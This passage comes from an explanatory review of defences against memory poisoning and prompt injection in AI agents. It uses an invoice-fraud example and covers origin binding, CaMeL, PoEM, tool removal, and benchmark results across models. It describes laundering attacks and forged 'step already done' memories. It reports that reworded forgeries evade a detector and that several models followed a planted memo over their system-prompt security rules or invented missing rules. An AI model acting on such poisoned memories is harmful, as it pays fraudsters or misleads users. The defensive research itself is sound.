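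An office assistant is closer to the second case, because it learns invoice dates and payment terms mainly from suppliers' emails. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the context untrusted entries can fill, instead of lowering their scores, but nobody has tested this version yet. The assistant would still see an email from Halden, and a large number of emails couldn't push out the company's own records.

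### Binding authority to origin

Ranking affects which memories the model reads. Louck's design lets the model read untrusted memories but doesn't let those memories alone determine a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. Karunanidhi cites this design as a stronger objection to trust scores, because it deals with attackers who make an untrusted memory's label look trustworthy.

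Louck identifies three ways to launder a text. The agent can summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. The design works as follows:

1. When the runtime stores a text, it labels it according to the channel: user, trusted tool, agent or outside source. The wording has no effect on the label.
2. Anything made from outside text keeps the outside label. This includes the agent's summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received outside text.
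3. Before a consequential action, the runtime checks where the important value came from, such as the account number for a payment.
4. If the value came from outside, two independent trusted sources must support it, or the user must confirm the action.
5. A confirmation covers one action, with a particular tool, value and amount, and works only once.

If the fraudster's email supplied a new account number for Halden, the assistant could store and mention it but couldn't send money to it. Five emails giving the same number wouldn't change this, because none of them is a trusted source. If the manager confirmed a payment and the account number then changed, the confirmation would no longer be valid.

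Louck used TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system can change from step to step. A program then checked every state that a small model of the memory could reach, with three stored items and at most two sessions. The check produced three results:

- If the decision to act depends on the content of a memory, or on a record of its history that rewriting can alter, an attacker can launder text past it.
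- If the runtime doesn't record the origin when it stores the text, an attack can succeed.
- With the full design, no attack succeeded in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

Louck also had the program check that no single step could break the security rule, and argued by hand that the number of items and sessions doesn't matter. There is still no complete machine-checked proof that covers memories of every size.

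The proof assumes that every label is correct when the runtime assigns it, that the attacker can't confirm actions as the user, and that the two trusted sources are independent. A fraudster who broke into the accounting program could give a false account number a trusted label. Louck argues that requiring two sources limits this damage. But in the published procedure, that requirement applies only to values with the outside label, so a false value that already has a trusted label would pass.

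The check before each action also enforces almost exactly the rule that the proof is meant to establish. The proof is useful because it shows that no sequence of steps gets around the rule, but it can't show that a real company will label its channels correctly. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes cryptographic proof of origin for prompts, which would make labels harder to forge. Rahman and Kim note that such signatures prove only that an authorised program wrote an entry, not that the entry is true.

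Louck compared the design with simpler defences on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of each memory's history | 0% | 47% |
| Protection within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Origin binding | 0% | 0% |

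Louck built the benchmark and wrote simplified versions of the rival defences, so the comparison may favour origin binding. Louck also connected origin binding to Mem0, where it blocked all the attacks in 96 runs. Without origin binding, half the attacks succeeded. Mem0 rewrites what it stores, but the runtime kept the origin labels in a separate record.

The check takes about a millionth of a second, so the main burden on users is the extra confirmations. Louck reports that the design allowed every legitimate action, but this counts only actions that two trusted sources supported. Actions that relied on one outside source all needed the user's approval. Halden's new terms come from Halden alone, so the manager would have to confirm a payment based on them. If the assistant read one outside email in a session and then summarised the whole session, the summary would also get the outside label,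 which could lead to more confirmations later. Louck didn't measure how often this would happen in a working day, or how carefully people would review each request.

Origin binding also doesn't stop false answers. The manager could ask about Halden's terms, hear "7 days" from the assistant, and make the payment by hand.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, keeps untrusted text from changing the agent's plan. As Karunanidhi explains, it separates control flow (the steps of the program) from data flow (the values those steps use), and attaches permissions to each value. When the manager asks about invoice 1182, the steps might be to open the supplier's email, find the invoice date, look up the payment terms and send a reply. The email can supply the date, but a hidden instruction in it can't add a step that forwards the invoice to someone else, even if no detector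 recognises the instruction.

Persistent memory complicates the separation because a value can outlive the session that read it. If the runtime saves text from an outside email without its restrictions, the next session may treat the text as trusted. Louck's row for protection within one session shows this problem. It uses a simplified rule to represent CaMeL and a similar system, Fides, instead of testing CaMeL itself. The rule assumes the memory is clean, so it did no better than no defence. This result shows why the restrictions must be stored with the value.

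A false fact such as the 7-day terms can do harm without changing any steps. CaMeL's permissions could stop the assistant from using an untrusted value in a payment, but the separation can't show that the value is wrong.

### Permissions and confirmations

A simpler way to limit an agent is to take away a tool. Leong removed the agent's tool for reading stored memories during the session in which the attack was due to take effect, though the agent could still see the memories' names. The attack's success rate fell to 0% on eight of nine open models.

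The ninth model, QwQ-32B, did worse with the memory tool removed. With no defence, it stored the hostile rule but always declined to send the email. When it had no memory tool, it found the memo that the rule came from, which was still in the document collection, and followed it in all 40 runs. Leong suggests that the model gave a company document more authority than its own note.

Leong reports no loss of usefulness from this defence, since the agents completed all their tasks when there was no attack. But an agent that can't read its memories loses most of their benefit. Two models invented email rules to replace the ones they couldn't read. Those rules happened to be harmless, but in the office, an assistant without access to Halden's terms might invent a due date.

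User confirmation lets the agent keep its tools while a person decides on the risky actions. The confirmation has to match what the agent finally does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies cases where an approval is no longer valid by the time the agent makes a lasting change. For example, the manager might approve a payment at 9:00, and a new email might change the account number in memory at 9:05. Before sending the money at 9:10, the runtime should check that the approval is still current and covers the same payment. The manager can still approve a false account number by mistake, so it helps if the request also shows where the number came from.

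Skills need similar checks. Dash and colleagues note that Hermes saves the skills it writes without filtering them or asking for approval. An employee who reviewed new skills could reject one that takes payment terms from the latest email. Scanners can examine skills from a public registry, but scanning a skill doesn't restrict what it can do afterwards. A check before each payment would apply to any account number, whether it came from an email, a memory or a skill. Origin binding would work here only if the runtime also labelled the skill files.

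### Checking whether a step really happened

An attacker can also plant a false memory that a safety step is already done. The assistant might read in its memory that it has verified Halden's new bank details, so it skips the verification and pays. Rahman and Kim call such entries forged reasoning. They tested SENTINEL, a defence that scans an agent's notes for suspicious wording, and found that it gave no protection once another language model had reworded the forgeries.

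Their own system, PoEM, ignores the wording. Whenever the agent carries out a safety step, trusted code outside the model adds an entry to a log. Each entry includes an authentication code that depends on the previous entry and a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't add or change an entry unnoticed. When the agent tries to skip a step, the runtime looks for a matching entry for the same subject. If there isn't one, the agent has to carry out the step.

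Rahman and Kim tested this on three models with three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and making a purchase. No forged memory succeeded, and PoEM never stopped an agent from skipping a step it had actually done. SENTINEL blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations. With a log of realistic size, PoEM added about 0.12% to the time of one model call.

The attacker in this study can write to memory but can't change the agent's code. The log covers only the steps that a developer has connected to it, so if an employee verified the bank details by telephone, it would need a reliable way to record the call. A matching entry also doesn't prove that the details are still correct. If the assistant verified Halden's account in March and the fraudster's new number arrived in June, the log would help only if its entries identified the account number and not just the supplier.

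### How well models resist on their own

Even without an added defence, some models refuse to store or follow hostile instructions. Leong ran the attack 100 times each on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and it never succeeded. Sonnet didn't save the false rule. Haiku saved a warning about the attack instead, then read the warning in the later session and refused to act. In a first test of 18 open models, 11 stored the rule and followed it every time. Leong chose the nine models for the main experiment from those 11, so the 89% success rate doesn't describe open models in general.

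The 95% confidence interval for each Claude model runs from 0% to 3.7%, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Leong used one attack document and reports running the models at a temperature of 0, so the 100 runs may have been close to repetitions of a single test. They don't show how the models would respond to an attacker who kept trying new wording.

Other results vary widely between models. In one of Louck's tests, openly worded attacks with no defence in place succeeded in 10% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 52% with GPT-5 and 68% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Rahman and Kim's experiments, reworded claims that a safety step was complete fooled GPT-4o in 98% of trials but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in only 44%. Rahman and Kim think the stronger model was better at picking up what the notes implied. These are older models, but the result suggests that more capable models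 aren't always harder to mislead.

Newer models can still believe false facts from untrusted sources, even if they are good at refusing instructions from them. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions in Karunanidhi's experiment, where accuracy fell to 30%. Its instructions were to answer only from the retrieved memories, so it had no independent way to check them.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training may lower the success rate of attacks but can't guarantee that an agent will refuse an unauthorised action. A fixed check in the runtime can give that guarantee for the actions it covers, if its labels and permissions are correct. An instruction to the model can be much weaker. Leong's prompt-based defence put four security rules in the system prompt, including one against sending data to unknown addresses, but they made a difference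 for only one of the nine models. Seven others treated the false memo as a legal requirement that overrode the rules.

### Lost usefulness and extra tokens

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence's drawbacks matter even when nobody attacks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these drawbacks with Mem0 as the memory and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the model. The experiment ran each defence three times on the first 150 messages of five LoCoMo conversations and 255 questions. None of the conversations contained an attack, so everything a defence blocked was a false alarm.

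| Defence | Extra tokens | Blocked or withheld | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | 0% | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.7 points |
| Block messages that didn't come from the user | 0% | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.8 points |
| Language model checks each message before storage | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 points |
| Language model checks each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 checks | +0.6 points |
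| All four | 4.5% | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 points |

The experiment detected no loss of accuracy from any of the defences, but it could have missed a loss of one or two points. The apparent gains of 4.7 points aren't good evidence that the defences improve accuracy. Blocking one message changes which memories the system extracts afterwards, and results for a single conversation moved by up to 9 points even when a defence blocked nothing.

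An earlier version of the study reported that checking retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but that test used a different model to answer the questions when the defence was on. Bhowmik later ran that model without the defence and found that switching models alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. With the same model in both conditions, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the defence on (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +3.8).

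Some of the harm also doesn't show up in accuracy. The check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 withheld memories and found good reason to remove only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but the answer went from correct to wrong in only three of those cases. The model judged each memory without seeing the question or the original message, and it could reject the same memory repeatedly. Bhowmik suggests showing it both the question and the message, which would use more tokens.

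The provenance check didn't reduce accuracy on LoCoMo, but this is weak evidence of how it would affect real work, because LoCoMo doesn't record where messages came from. The runtime treated them all as the user's, so the check had nothing to block. In the office it would block every supplier's email. When Karunanidhi put the answers in untrusted text, distrusting that text cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. Most companies would probably see a loss between these extremes, depending on how much of the information their agents need comes from outside.

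Bhowmik also didn't test any checks before actions, such as Louck's confirmations. Such checks may use almost no tokens but still take up an employee's time. Detectors can also hinder agents that carry out tasks. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### What OWASP recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "memory and context poisoning" (ASI06) in its 2026 top ten for agentic applications. According to Singh, it recommends tracking provenance. Singh's and Louck's experiments show that the tracking has to continue through summaries and trusted tools, because an attacker can easily get around a label attached only to the first copy.

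Dash and colleagues recommend first narrowing the policy on what the agent may save. They also advise developers to keep outside text separate from the user's messages when the agent decides what to store, and to check new entries before the agent uses them. For the invoice assistant, the policy could be to save payment terms only from a signed contract or after the finance department has confirmed them. The assistant would then not store either of the fraudster's emails as an instruction or a fact. When a supplier did change its terms, an employee would have to confirm the change before the assistant could save it.
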